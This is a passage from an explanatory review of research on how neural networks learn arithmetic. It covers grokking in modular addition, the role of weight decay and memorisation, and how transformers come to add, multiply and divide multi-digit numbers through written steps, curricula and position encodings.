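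The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the answers are 2 and 12. The scores reflect this weakness:

- Clock: cos(angle of the sum − angle of c)
- Pizza: |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × cos(angle of the sum − angle of c)

For 1 + 2 and 10 + 5, the clock method gives the right answer a score of 1. The pizza method gives it 0.97 for 1 + 2 but only 0.26 for 10 + 5. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. In one network trained on addition mod 59, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in scores on each main circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. That network got 33% of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91% with three. Numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the other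 circles can make up for a low score on one.

Which method a network learns depends partly on its design. The clock method has to multiply information about one number by information about the other, which attention makes easy. The pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute. When Zhong and colleagues weakened attention, networks switched from the clock to the pizza at a fairly sharp point. All of their one-layer networks had perfect accuracy on unseen sums, but only 34% had clearly circular representations of numbers. Researchers understand the clock and the pizza best, but there are other general solutions.

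#### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would fit several numbers. In the networks, each frequency similarly boosts a group of answers, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies boost. McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies grew only logarithmically with the modulus, as they had predicted.

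This depends partly on the level of detail, as in Seiller's example of Euclid's method. The clock and the pizza differ in how they combine two numbers on one circle, but both add up evidence from several circles. Like the two partial rules for 47 + 38, the circles work independently, and their results can be combined in any order. But the computation on each circle has ordered steps, and the circles together give the right answer for every pair, so the whole still counts as an exact procedure.

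The method also appears outside transformers that read tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to produce a picture of the answer from pictures of the two numbers. The generator also grokked, and it combined the numbers with the same trigonometric identities.

### Why the general solution replaces stored answers

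Training continues after a network gets every training sum right. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, keeps falling as the gap between the right answer's score and the other scores grows. Larger weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) can widen this gap. Many experiments also use weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay determines which solution survives. They call a circuit efficient if it produces a large lead with small weights. Grokking happens under three conditions: the network can fit the training data either by memorising or with a general solution, the general solution is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. The network memorises first because that is quicker to learn, and weight decay later shifts it to the more efficient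 solution. In a simple simulation, making the general solution less efficient prevented generalisation, while making the two equally quick to learn removed the delay before generalisation.

The general solution has a lower penalty than memorisation only when the dataset is large enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each memorised sum adds 2 units of penalty and that the rotation method adds 3,000 units however many sums there are. Memorisation then has the lower penalty for any dataset with fewer than 1,500 sums.

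| Sums in the training set | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general solution | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Memorising |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Neither |
| 3,800 | 7,600 | 3,000 | General |

The two penalties are equal at 1,500 sums, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay would double every penalty in the table but leave the critical size unchanged.

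To check the assumption about weight size, the researchers measured the weights of networks that could only memorise, because their training answers were random, and of networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method. Memorising required larger weights as the dataset grew, while the general solution did not. Weight sizes varied a lot between runs, though, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than general ones.

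#### Going back to memorising

Surprisingly, the account also predicts that a network that has learned the general solution from 3,800 sums will go back to memorising if it continues training on only 500 of them. The general solution still gets all 500 right, but memorising so few answers is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table for addition mod 113 until they made no errors, then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the omitted sums fell almost to zero, an effect they called ungrokking. As predicted, the fall was sharp and came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay.

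Researchers expected that some networks near the critical size might settle on a mixture of memorization and the general solution. Of 200 training runs, at least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, including one with 83% accuracy on unseen sums. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the training data before generalising fully.

As children practise sums, they also move from a general method, counting, to remembering the answers, but they can still count. A network that has ungrokked, meaning it has gone from a general solution back to memorized answers, gives wrong answers to almost all sums outside its training data.

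### Grokking without weight decay

This explanation had a problem from the start, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their account was incomplete and suggested that training itself might favour efficient circuits even without a penalty. However, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting).

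Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors can explain why networks often fail to grok without regularization. Once a network has fitted the training sums, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. To turn scores into probabilities, the computer takes the exponential of each one and adds them up. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's score leads by about 16, the other answers' terms are lost to rounding, the loss becomes exactly zero and the network largely stops learning.

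The researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. When they instead removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, networks generalised without the long delay. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue.

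*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights ended up larger than they began, and presents this as evidence against the efficiency account. This shows that weights don't have to shrink for a network to grok. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because Varma and colleagues compared the weights that two circuits need to produce the same scores, not a network's weights at the start and end of training. Rounding errors don't explain why ungrokking happened at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. The efficiency account therefore still explains grokking well when networks are trained with weight decay, but it doesn't explain grokking in general.

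#### How much weight decay helps

Recent experiments confirm that weight decay usually speeds up grokking. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together, with three runs at each setting.

| Weight decay | Average steps until addition generalised |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 |
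| 0 | Did not generalise |

At the weaker settings, halving the weight decay roughly doubled the training time needed to generalise. The bottom row is hard to interpret because, if a run ends too soon, a network that needs ten times as long looks the same as one that will never generalise. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) concludes that weight decay below about 1.0 suppresses generalisation however long training lasts. But it counted a run as a failure if the network had not generalised within 150,000 steps, and the networks in the table generalised at much weaker settings.

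Too much weight decay prevents learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 weights learned addition mod 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at a setting of 0.1 and none at 1.0. A setting of 1.0 worked best in the table above, so the best setting depends on the network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best setting for a transformer was 5,000 times that for a simpler network, mostly because the two used different training algorithms.

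Weight decay may also help a network keep a general solution. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without it generalised but lost that ability much later. A small amount of weight decay kept accuracy stable. Unlike in ungrokking, the training data was not reduced before this collapse.

### A race between two solutions

If a network can learn the general solution faster than it can memorise, it should generalise without delay. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this with division modulo various primes. They measured how long transformers of different sizes took to generalise, and how long the same transformers took to memorise an equally large set of random answers.

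Small networks memorised slowly. When the data took up a tenth of a network's estimated storage capacity, memorising it took about 37 passes through the data, according to a curve fitted to the results. When the data took up half the capacity, it took about 3,100 passes. Many small networks could have memorised all the data but generalised without delay, because they learned the general solution first. Larger networks memorised first and generalised later, which is called grokking. The network size at which grokking began was correlated with the size at which memorising and generalising took equally long, but the two sizes consistently differed somewhat.

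They also extrapolated these trends to larger primes, which have larger tables and so take longer to memorise, and predicted that above a prime of about 168, no size of network would grok reliably. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in every one of its ten runs. So a network does not have to memorise answers first to learn modular arithmetic. They acknowledge that a network may also memorise some answers while it is learning to generalise, so the measured time to generalise does not isolate the time taken to find the general solution.

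The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can also affect which solution a network reaches. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) trained networks on 20% of the sums mod 127. Networks with small learning rates learned the trigonometric solution, while those with a larger rate memorised the same data. The outcome therefore depends on more than the amount of data, and a critical dataset size holds only for a particular way of training.

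#### The same curve without memorising

A late jump in test accuracy doesn't establish that a network memorised anything. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studied a linear network on a noisy task where it could not memorise the training data, yet its error on new data stayed high for a long time and then fell abruptly. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found similar delays in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. The evidence of memorising is stronger for modular addition, because networks reach perfect accuracy on the training sums while doing no better than chance on the rest.

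### Trading fit against complexity

In modular addition, the memorised and general solutions can both fit the training data almost perfectly, but in other tasks memorising fits better. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied such tasks, including one in which a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. Each urn has its own mix of colours, and training uses a fixed set of urns.

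The network can memorise the mix of colours in each training urn, then predict by working out which urn the balls come from and using its stored mix. Or it can predict by counting the colours drawn so far, which also works for urns it has never seen. On the training urns, memorising gives better predictions, especially after only a few draws, but it is more complex because the network has to store every urn's mix.

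Wurgaft and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between fit and complexity. In their model, the network's preference for memorising is

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from training builds up. The network mostly counts colours when η is negative and mostly relies on stored urns when η is positive.

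Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 and C is 5. After 100 units of training, η is 0.1 × 10 − 5 = −4, so the network behaves almost entirely like a counter. At 2,500 units, η is 0 and the strategies are equally likely. By 10,000 units, η is 5 and memorising has taken over. If more urns doubled C to 10, the switch would come at 10,000 units instead of 2,500. In practice it would come even later, because more urns also reduce memorising's advantage in fit.

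To estimate complexity, the researchers wrote each strategy as a program with its data and measured its compressed size. They fitted three constants to a sample of training runs, and the model then closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under conditions they hadn't used for fitting. This strongly supports the trade-off in these tasks, although other explanations for why networks favour simple solutions might fit as well.

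In these experiments the network generalises first and memorises later, the reverse of grokking. The equation can explain the end point in modular addition, since the simpler solution should win when both fit equally well. It also implies that the simpler solution should be ahead from the start, but networks that grok begin by memorising. The equation doesn't include how long a network takes to find each solution, which Song and Ye measured. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that a program's length may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

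### How varied the training tasks are

A network trained on more urns has more to memorise, as does one trained on more sums. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows the effect of adding tasks in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model's error on new tasks rose during training when it had 10 training tasks, but fell steadily when it had 100.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a network to predict the next state in sequences that moved among ten states. Each training task used a different table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. The network could memorise these tables or look back at what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence.

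They found two thresholds in the number of tables. Below the lower threshold, the network memorised without learning to use what had followed the current state. The general circuit takes the same time to form however many tables there are, so it forms first only if there are enough tables to slow memorisation. Above the lower threshold, the network learned the general solution first but later switched to memorising.

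When the number of tables was above the upper threshold, the network kept the general solution for as long as the researchers trained it. Their analysis suggests that the network lacked the capacity to store and retrieve that many tables reliably. Just below this threshold, halving the distance between the number of tables and the threshold made the general solution last about four times as long.

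Wurgaft and colleagues disagree that variety alone keeps a network general forever. Even with many tasks, they saw networks slowly move towards memorising. They agree that the switch to memorising could take infinitely long if the two strategies made almost the same predictions. A limited training run can't show whether the switch would come very late or never, so the evidence for a permanent general solution depends on the explanation about capacity.

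The quantity of training data can increase without its variety increasing. A network trained on a million sequences from ten tables has only ten tables to memorise. In modular addition, each sum is a separate answer to memorise, so adding new sums increases both quantity and variety.

### Memorised answers are not heuristics

In all these modular addition experiments, the network first memorises answers, which don't help it with unseen sums. A heuristic, by contrast, narrows down the answer even to a sum the learner has never practised. Replacing memorised answers with a general solution is therefore different from replacing heuristics with an exact procedure.

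Varma and colleagues write that their explanation depends on having no circuits between the memorising and the general ones. Ordinary addition has many in between, such as rules about size and last digits, so it is unclear whether a network that learns it should show a sharp transition like grokking, improve gradually or stop at a set of heuristics.

Gibson and colleagues' experiment contains a closer parallel. Their network first predicted the next state from how often each state had appeared so far. This is a heuristic because it ignores the current state, but it works to some extent on tables the network has never seen. When there were enough tables, the network switched abruptly to the best general method for the task, which uses what had followed the current state earlier. But that method estimates probabilities and needs only one more piece of information than the heuristic, whereas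 column addition takes a series of steps.

If the efficiency account is right, longer numbers might push a network towards such steps. Once a network has the two partial rules for numbers up to 99, it doesn't need larger weights to handle more two-digit sums, so weight decay puts little pressure on it to switch to column addition. Longer numbers would add that pressure, because the partial rules would need larger weights to handle them but the column procedure wouldn't. Experiments on modular addition can't test this idea, because a network with one token for each number from 0 to 112 can't take in a longer number.

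## Training networks on multi-digit arithmetic

If each digit is a separate token, a network has to learn which digits belong in the same column and how a carry passes between columns. Researchers can then test the network on longer numbers and track each digit of the answer separately during training. Column addition works from right to left, so a network learning this procedure should master the ones digit first.

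Transformers normally write an answer from left to right, so they must write the highest digit before any of the lower digits that could affect it. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Lee and colleagues avoided this by reversing the answer, so 85 is written as 58. Small transformers learned addition more easily this way, and many later experiments copied the format. One plausible explanation was that reversal lets the network carry as people do.

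### Learning addition from the highest digit down

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the ones. When the researchers reversed the digits of the answers, so that the network wrote the thousands digit last, it still learned that digit first, and training took longer.

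The pattern held with the input numbers reversed, with the answer's digits in shuffled order, in networks up to ten times larger, and in training that started from Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on text. It held only partly in one different design, which lets every token draw on all the tokens written so far. In that network, the ones digit started later than the tens digit but eventually overtook it.

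Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The information that one quantity gives about another is zero when the two are independent. Suppose the ones digit of one number is 7 and the ones digit of the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The ones digit of the sum is then also equally likely to be any digit, so knowing the 7 doesn't help predict it. Knowing a number's highest digit does help predict the sum, since a number that starts with 9 makes a large total more likely.

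Knowing whether a column carries narrows the possible values of the answer's digit, given one of the input digits. If an input digit is 7 and the column doesn't carry, the answer's digit there must be 7, 8 or 9. If the column carries, the digit must be between 0 and 6. For two numbers with random digits, the mutual information between an input digit and the answer's digit in the same column rises from 0 to about 0.42 bits once the carry is known.

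In the four-number sums, the thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column. A network can begin to learn it from the leading input digits alone, then use it to find a pattern in the hundreds digit. The network must track the carry from the tens column to get the hundreds digit right, and this makes the tens digit easier to learn. Consistent with this account, each sharp drop in the network's error came as the mutual information between the input digits and its predictions reached the level in the training data.

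#### Scrambling the highest digit

If lower digits depend on higher ones in this way, randomizing the thousands digit should keep the network from learning the rest. The researchers reversed the training answers and replaced the thousands digit in each with a random digit from 0 to 3. Even after hundreds of thousands of training steps, the network did little better than chance on most of the lower digits. This change would not have affected a network learning the school procedure, because the ones, tens and hundreds never depend on the thousands.

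Random answers could also have disrupted training in general. To test this, the researchers kept the answers correct but left the thousands digit out of the training score. The other three digits still had error rates near 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

Scrambling digits below the thousands blocked learning less consistently. With reversed answers, scrambling the hundreds digit prevented the network from learning the ones, but scrambling the tens did not. With answers in the ordinary order, the network still learned the tens and ones when the hundreds were scrambled, but took about five times as long. The thousands digit clearly matters most, but the idea that learning one digit allows the network to learn the next is too simple for the others.

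#### From a rough total to an exact one

At each stage of training, the network's wrong answers roughly followed a bell curve centred on the correct answer. Early on, they were often off by hundreds. After about 10,000 steps the errors had shrunk to tens, and after 60,000 steps nearly all the wrong answers were within 20 of the correct total.

Unlike the networks that memorised modular sums, this one had a useful heuristic for unseen problems early on, and its estimates became more accurate until they were usually exact. The researchers looked only at its outputs, so it is less clear what it computes at the end. They also tested networks on sums of three-digit numbers in which every column produces the largest possible carry, such as 999 + 999. Accuracy was 99.99% for two numbers and 95.17% for four. A network that relied only on estimates would probably do badly on such sums, so these networks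 must handle carries fairly well, at least for the number lengths they were trained on.

### A network that learns the ones digit first

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found the opposite order. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, writing the answer from left to right, as usual. It learned the ones digit much faster than the others. They attribute this to the ones column never receiving a carry.

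Qiu and colleagues also sorted the problems by difficulty. The network first learned columns that receive no carry, then columns that receive one, and finally columns that receive a carry and pass one on. Almost any learner would master a part of a task before a harder part that depends on it, so their suggestion that transformers may share cognitive processes with human learners goes too far.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
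|---|---|---|
| Problem | Four numbers of up to three digits | Two numbers of five digits |
| Layers | 6 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Measure | Share of wrong digits | Training loss for each digit |
| First digit learned | Highest | Ones |

The number of addends can't explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to add two numbers, and these networks again learned the highest digit first. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also reports that a transformer adding two numbers, writing its answers in reverse digit order, learned the highest digit before it learned the whole task.

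Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups measured learning, though this is an inference that neither group tested. In a sum of two numbers, the highest digit of the answer is only a carry, 0 or 1. A network that uses only the leading digits can get it right about 95% of the time, because those digits determine the carry unless they add up to 9. That happens in one sum in ten, and a guess is then right about half the time. The error rate can therefore fall early, while the loss stays above zero until the network also uses the lower columns. The ones digit has no such intermediate stage, but a network that has learned the 100 sums of two single digits gets it exactly right.

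This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' networks were still at chance on the ones digit while they were improving on the tens digit. The number of layers and the learning rate are other possible causes. Training the two networks on the same sums and recording both measures would help separate these causes. Until someone does this, we can't treat either order as the way transformers learn addition.

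### When partial rules interfere

The mix of training problems affects which rules a network learns and how well those rules work together. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to identify the larger of two four-digit numbers or indicate that they were equal. An exact procedure compares the first digits and moves one place to the right only if they match. The two numbers were equal in 20% of the training pairs.

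The networks were tested on pairs of numbers that differ in only one digit, such as 9157 and 1157. At first they got better at pairs with different thousands digits. After about 200 training steps they temporarily got worse at these pairs, apparently because they were learning to answer "equal" when digits match, and three of the four digits in these pairs do. Later they learned to handle both cases. The temporary drop also appeared with other random starting points.

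Children also keep several strategies at once, but they usually choose one for each problem. In the network, two partial rules seem to have contributed to the same answer, one favouring "larger" and the other "equal". A bag of heuristics would behave like this if nothing determined which rule took priority.

#### Sorting with pieces of different numbers

A high test score can be misleading, as a network trained to sort four numbers shows. When the numbers were drawn at random from 0 to 9,999, the network became perfect on new problems of the same kind. But when the four numbers all had different lengths, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920, it was right less than 10% of the time. The chance of drawing such a set at random is about 1 in 57,000, so 100,000 training problems would contain about two.

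The researchers then balanced the data so that three-digit and four-digit numbers were equally common and many numbers began with the same digits. The network soon learned how long each number in its output should be, but for a while it did not use length when choosing the smallest number. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it began its answer with a 2, presumably because 2 is the smallest first digit. Errors of this kind peaked at 78% and then declined.

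Even after training, the network sometimes combined digits from different numbers to make new ones. For example, it could turn 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689 by swapping the last digits. A procedure that moves whole numbers could put them in the wrong order, but it could not create new numbers. The error occurred in 6.6% of problems where the second digits and the last digits implied opposite orders, compared with 3.6% where they agreed. It never occurred in test problems where the third digits differed.

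### Why multiplication is harder

In multiplication, one digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation column by column:

- s_k = the sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k
- c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10
- r_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) / 10, rounded down

Here a_i and b_j are digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, c_k is a digit of the answer and r_k is the carry. The first column receives no carry. For 47 × 38, the calculation goes as follows:

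- Ones: 7 × 8 = 56. Write 6, carry 5.
- Tens: 4 × 8 + 7 × 3 = 53, plus 5 is 58. Write 8, carry 5.
- Hundreds: 4 × 3 = 12, plus 5 is 17. Write 7, carry 1.
- Thousands: write 1. The answer is 1786.

In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digit pairs. The carries can exceed 30, while adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1.

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. The networks got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the complete answers. They learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned four of the middle ones. A 12-layer network did no better than a two-layer one.

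The researchers then found two ways to teach the two-layer network. In the first, they included written steps in the training examples and gradually removed them until the network had to answer directly, and it reached 100% accuracy. In the second, they gave it no written steps but also trained it to predict the running total s_k + r_(k−1) internally at each digit of the answer, and it reached 99%. Two layers are therefore enough for this task, and ordinary training was not leading the network to the intermediate results it needed.

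The network that learned from written steps that were removed during training appears to calculate in two stages. Its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier token positions, and its second layer retrieves the ones it needs. A probe could read the running total much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed.

#### Leaving room for the carry

A small change in format can have a similar effect. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million multiplications of four-digit numbers, without written steps. The one network trained with the digits written together got 1% of the answers right, while the three trained with a space between digits got 89%, 80% and 78%. Even with only one network trained without spaces, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

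A transformer predicts each token at the position just before it. Without spaces between digits, the position that represents one digit must also compute the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space helps because its position doesn't also have to represent a digit. They have not ruled out simpler explanations, such as that the extra tokens let the network do more computation.

They found that the activity at each space formed a ring, and that in the column they examined, the position on the ring corresponded to the carry. To test whether the network used this position, they patched in activity from another problem with a different carry but, in most cases, the same column sum. For every difference in carry they could test, the digit in that column changed as the new carry required in 95–100% of cases. In some other columns the change was partial, because the network still held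 the carry at a neighbouring position.

This comes close to the causal test for an exact procedure, in which changing an intermediate result should change the answer predictably. But because most pairs had the same column sum, the patch could have transferred the column's total rather than the carry alone. The network also got at least one answer in ten wrong, usually because a middle digit was off by one, and the researchers did not test it on longer numbers.

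In all these multiplication experiments, networks learned the digits at the ends before those in the middle. Zhao and colleagues saw the same order when networks multiplied a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. Mutual information can explain why networks learned the ones digit early in multiplication but not in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. A product is even if either number ends in an even digit, so knowing one number's last digit helps predict the last digit of the product, but it doesn't help predict the last digit of a sum.

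### What a fixed number of layers can do

A transformer passes each token through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. If each layer handled one column, a six-layer network could pass a carry across only six columns, so it could not compute the first digit of 99,999,999 + 1.

However, addition has a shortcut for finding all the carries at the same time. A column receives a carry if the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9 has digits that add up to 10 or more. In 99,999,999 + 1, that column is the ones column, where 9 + 1 = 10, so every other column receives a carry. Attention is well suited to this kind of search. Computer scientists have also long known that a fixed number of layers of simple counting units can multiply numbers of any length, as long as the number of units grows with the length of the numbers.

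So a fixed number of layers is a strict limit only for calculations that can't be shortened in this way. The difficulty in arithmetic is that the network has to learn the shortcut during training, and the shortcut may look nothing like the procedure taught in school.

A network can also learn a partial shortcut. Qiu and colleagues describe their addition network with a formula that uses only three columns for each digit of the answer. The formula fails when a carry must pass through two consecutive columns that each add up to 9, which affects about 1.4% of random five-digit sums. Their network with two attention heads got 98.7% right, close to what the formula predicts. Networks with four or more heads scored 100%, so they must have used more than three columns, at least on some problems.

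### Training on written steps

Writing out intermediate steps lets a network do more sequential computation than its fixed number of layers allows in a single pass. The network runs through all its layers again for every token it writes and can read its earlier results from the text, so it can use more steps for longer problems.

Qiu and colleagues tested written steps, reversed answers and extra layers, alone and together. Each multiplication problem had two five-digit numbers, and the written steps showed the first number multiplied by each digit of the second. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

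| Change to the one-layer network | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Reversed answers | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| More layers | 79.1 | 65.1 |
| Written steps | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| Reversed answers and more layers | 99.9 | 30.1 |
| Reversed answers and written steps | 99.6 | – |
| More layers and written steps | 99.3 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | – |

Reversing the answer's digits helps with multiplication, where carries move from right to left, once the network has more layers or written steps. It makes division worse, because long division starts with the highest digit. This supports the idea that reversal helps when it matches the order of the calculation, although the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that it doesn't always help.

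The table is also hard to reconcile with the other multiplication experiments. A deeper network trained with reversed answers got 99.9% right without written steps, while the 12-layer network that Bai and colleagues trained, also with reversed answers, stayed below 1% on shorter numbers. The amount of training data or other settings may explain the difference. The failures come from particular ways of training and don't mean that a transformer can't learn to multiply directly.

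#### The same steps in different detail

The amount of detail in the steps also matters. Zhao and colleagues tried two formats for their four-number sums. In the first, the network grouped the digits by place before writing the answer, so the hundreds in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 became 100(3 + 1 + 3 + 9). In the second, it also wrote the total for each place, such as 100(16).

The network needed about 60,000 training steps without written work, 10,000 with the first written format and 1,000 with the second. In both formats, it still learned the thousands digit first, rather than learning the digits from right to left as people might expect. With the second format, it learned the other three digits almost simultaneously.

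#### A teaching method that starts on the left

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) bases its written steps on GASING, an Indonesian method for teaching children arithmetic. The method works from left to right and corrects earlier digits when a carry appears. To add 47 and 38, a child adds 4 and 3 to get 7, then 7 and 8 to get 15. The child writes the 5 and changes the tens digit from 7 to 8, which gives 85. This order suits a transformer because a transformer also writes from left to right.

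Researchers trained a network with 86 million weights on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian, covering all four operations with numbers of up to three digits. The training data included fewer than 5% of the possible problems, but the network got more than 80% of new problems right.

During training, the researchers blocked the network's attention to selected parts of its written work. Even before accuracy rose, blocking a step that the next calculation needed harmed the network's predictions more than blocking an irrelevant one. At that point, the network often followed the right sequence of steps but made mistakes in single-digit calculations. Accuracy then rose from below 10% to about 60% as those mistakes became rarer.

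This is the reverse of the subtraction bugs that Brown and VanLehn described, where pupils can subtract single digits but follow a faulty procedure. The network had an advantage over those pupils because its training text spelled out every step of every problem. It learned which step comes next partly by learning how such texts are written.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir also found that the correct digit became easier to read from the network's activity just before it wrote the result of a small calculation. They compare this to people who have practised a sum so often that they remember the answer. The comparison is plausible, and consistent with a procedure that retrieves the result of each step from memory. But they did not train a network of the same size on the ordinary right-to-left method, so the experiment is no evidence that GASING works better than other written steps.

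### Teaching in stages

In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained networks with about 10.6 million weights, excluding token embeddings, on all four arithmetic operations with the steps written out. After 100,000 training steps, the networks got 100% of additions and subtractions right, but only 8% each of multiplications and divisions. Doubling the training from 50,000 steps had raised the overall score by only two percentage points.

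Kasliwal then made two changes. The first was to the written steps for division, which had required the network to guess large parts of the answer at once. The new steps followed ordinary long division, one digit at a time. For 3024 ÷ 6, the network divides 30 by 6, brings down the 2, then brings down the 4, and gets 504.

The second change was to teach in four stages: addition and subtraction, then the multiplication table, then longer multiplications, then long division. The later stages included some practice from earlier ones. After 30,000 steps, two versions of the network got 56% and 60% of divisions right.

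Each of those figures comes from only 25 problems. On a test of 1,000 divisions, both versions got about 33% right. They got 87% and 84% right with single-digit divisors, but only 9% and 12% with two-digit divisors.

An earlier staged curriculum that kept the old division steps had produced only 4% and 20% on the small test, so stages alone were not enough. Kasliwal did not try the new steps without the stages, so the new steps may account for most or all of the gain.

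Multiplication accuracy stayed at 0% on the small test even with the new curriculum. For 983 × 43, one network wrote all six partial products correctly but added them to get 43,992 instead of 42,269. The written steps required it to add all six at once, without writing subtotals. Breaking that sum into smaller additions might fix the problem, but Kasliwal has not tested this.

#### Forgetting a procedure

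The networks could also lose what they had learned. When the training data ran out, it restarted from the first stage, which contained only addition and subtraction. By step 50,000, accuracy with single-digit divisors had fallen from 87% to 0% in one network and from 84% to 2% in the other, while accuracy on addition and subtraction had risen to about 99%.

Children usually keep their old strategies, but nothing in these networks preserved a procedure once training on it stopped. Including some division problems in every stage would probably help, and Kasliwal recommends it.

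### From practised lengths to longer numbers

None of the networks in Kasliwal's study learned to add numbers of arbitrary length. At a checkpoint where one network got 93% of sums with up to three digits right, it failed all 486 four-digit sums. The test was harsh, because the written steps had never included thousands and the system split four-digit numbers into tokens irregularly. Still, a pupil who understood column addition could add one more column without being shown how.

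#### Telling the network which column a digit is in

To add in columns, a network has to match each digit with the digit in the same place in the other number. In 47 + 38, the 8 comes three tokens after the 7, but in 4747 + 3838, the final 8 comes five tokens after the final 7. A network that learns to look three tokens ahead has a heuristic that works only for two-digit numbers.

Transformers use a position encoding to represent where each token is. The usual encodings give a token's position from the start of the text or its distance from other tokens, but not which column a digit is in. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish and colleagues instead numbered the digits from the start of each number. They also reversed the numbers, so that the ones digit always came first and digits in the same column got the same label. During training they started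 the labels at random points, so that the network was also trained on the higher labels it would need for longer numbers.

Networks that the researchers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. These networks did much better on the length test than Kasliwal's, but the researchers had already solved the column-matching problem for them. The networks still had to learn to add digits and to handle carries over longer distances than they had seen in training.

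Such successes can be fragile. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Yongchao Zhou and colleagues got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times longer than those in training. But accuracy on the longer numbers varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training data, even though the networks did equally well on the lengths used in training. So a network's accuracy on familiar lengths may be very weak evidence that it has a procedure that works for longer ones.

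#### Which procedures should extend

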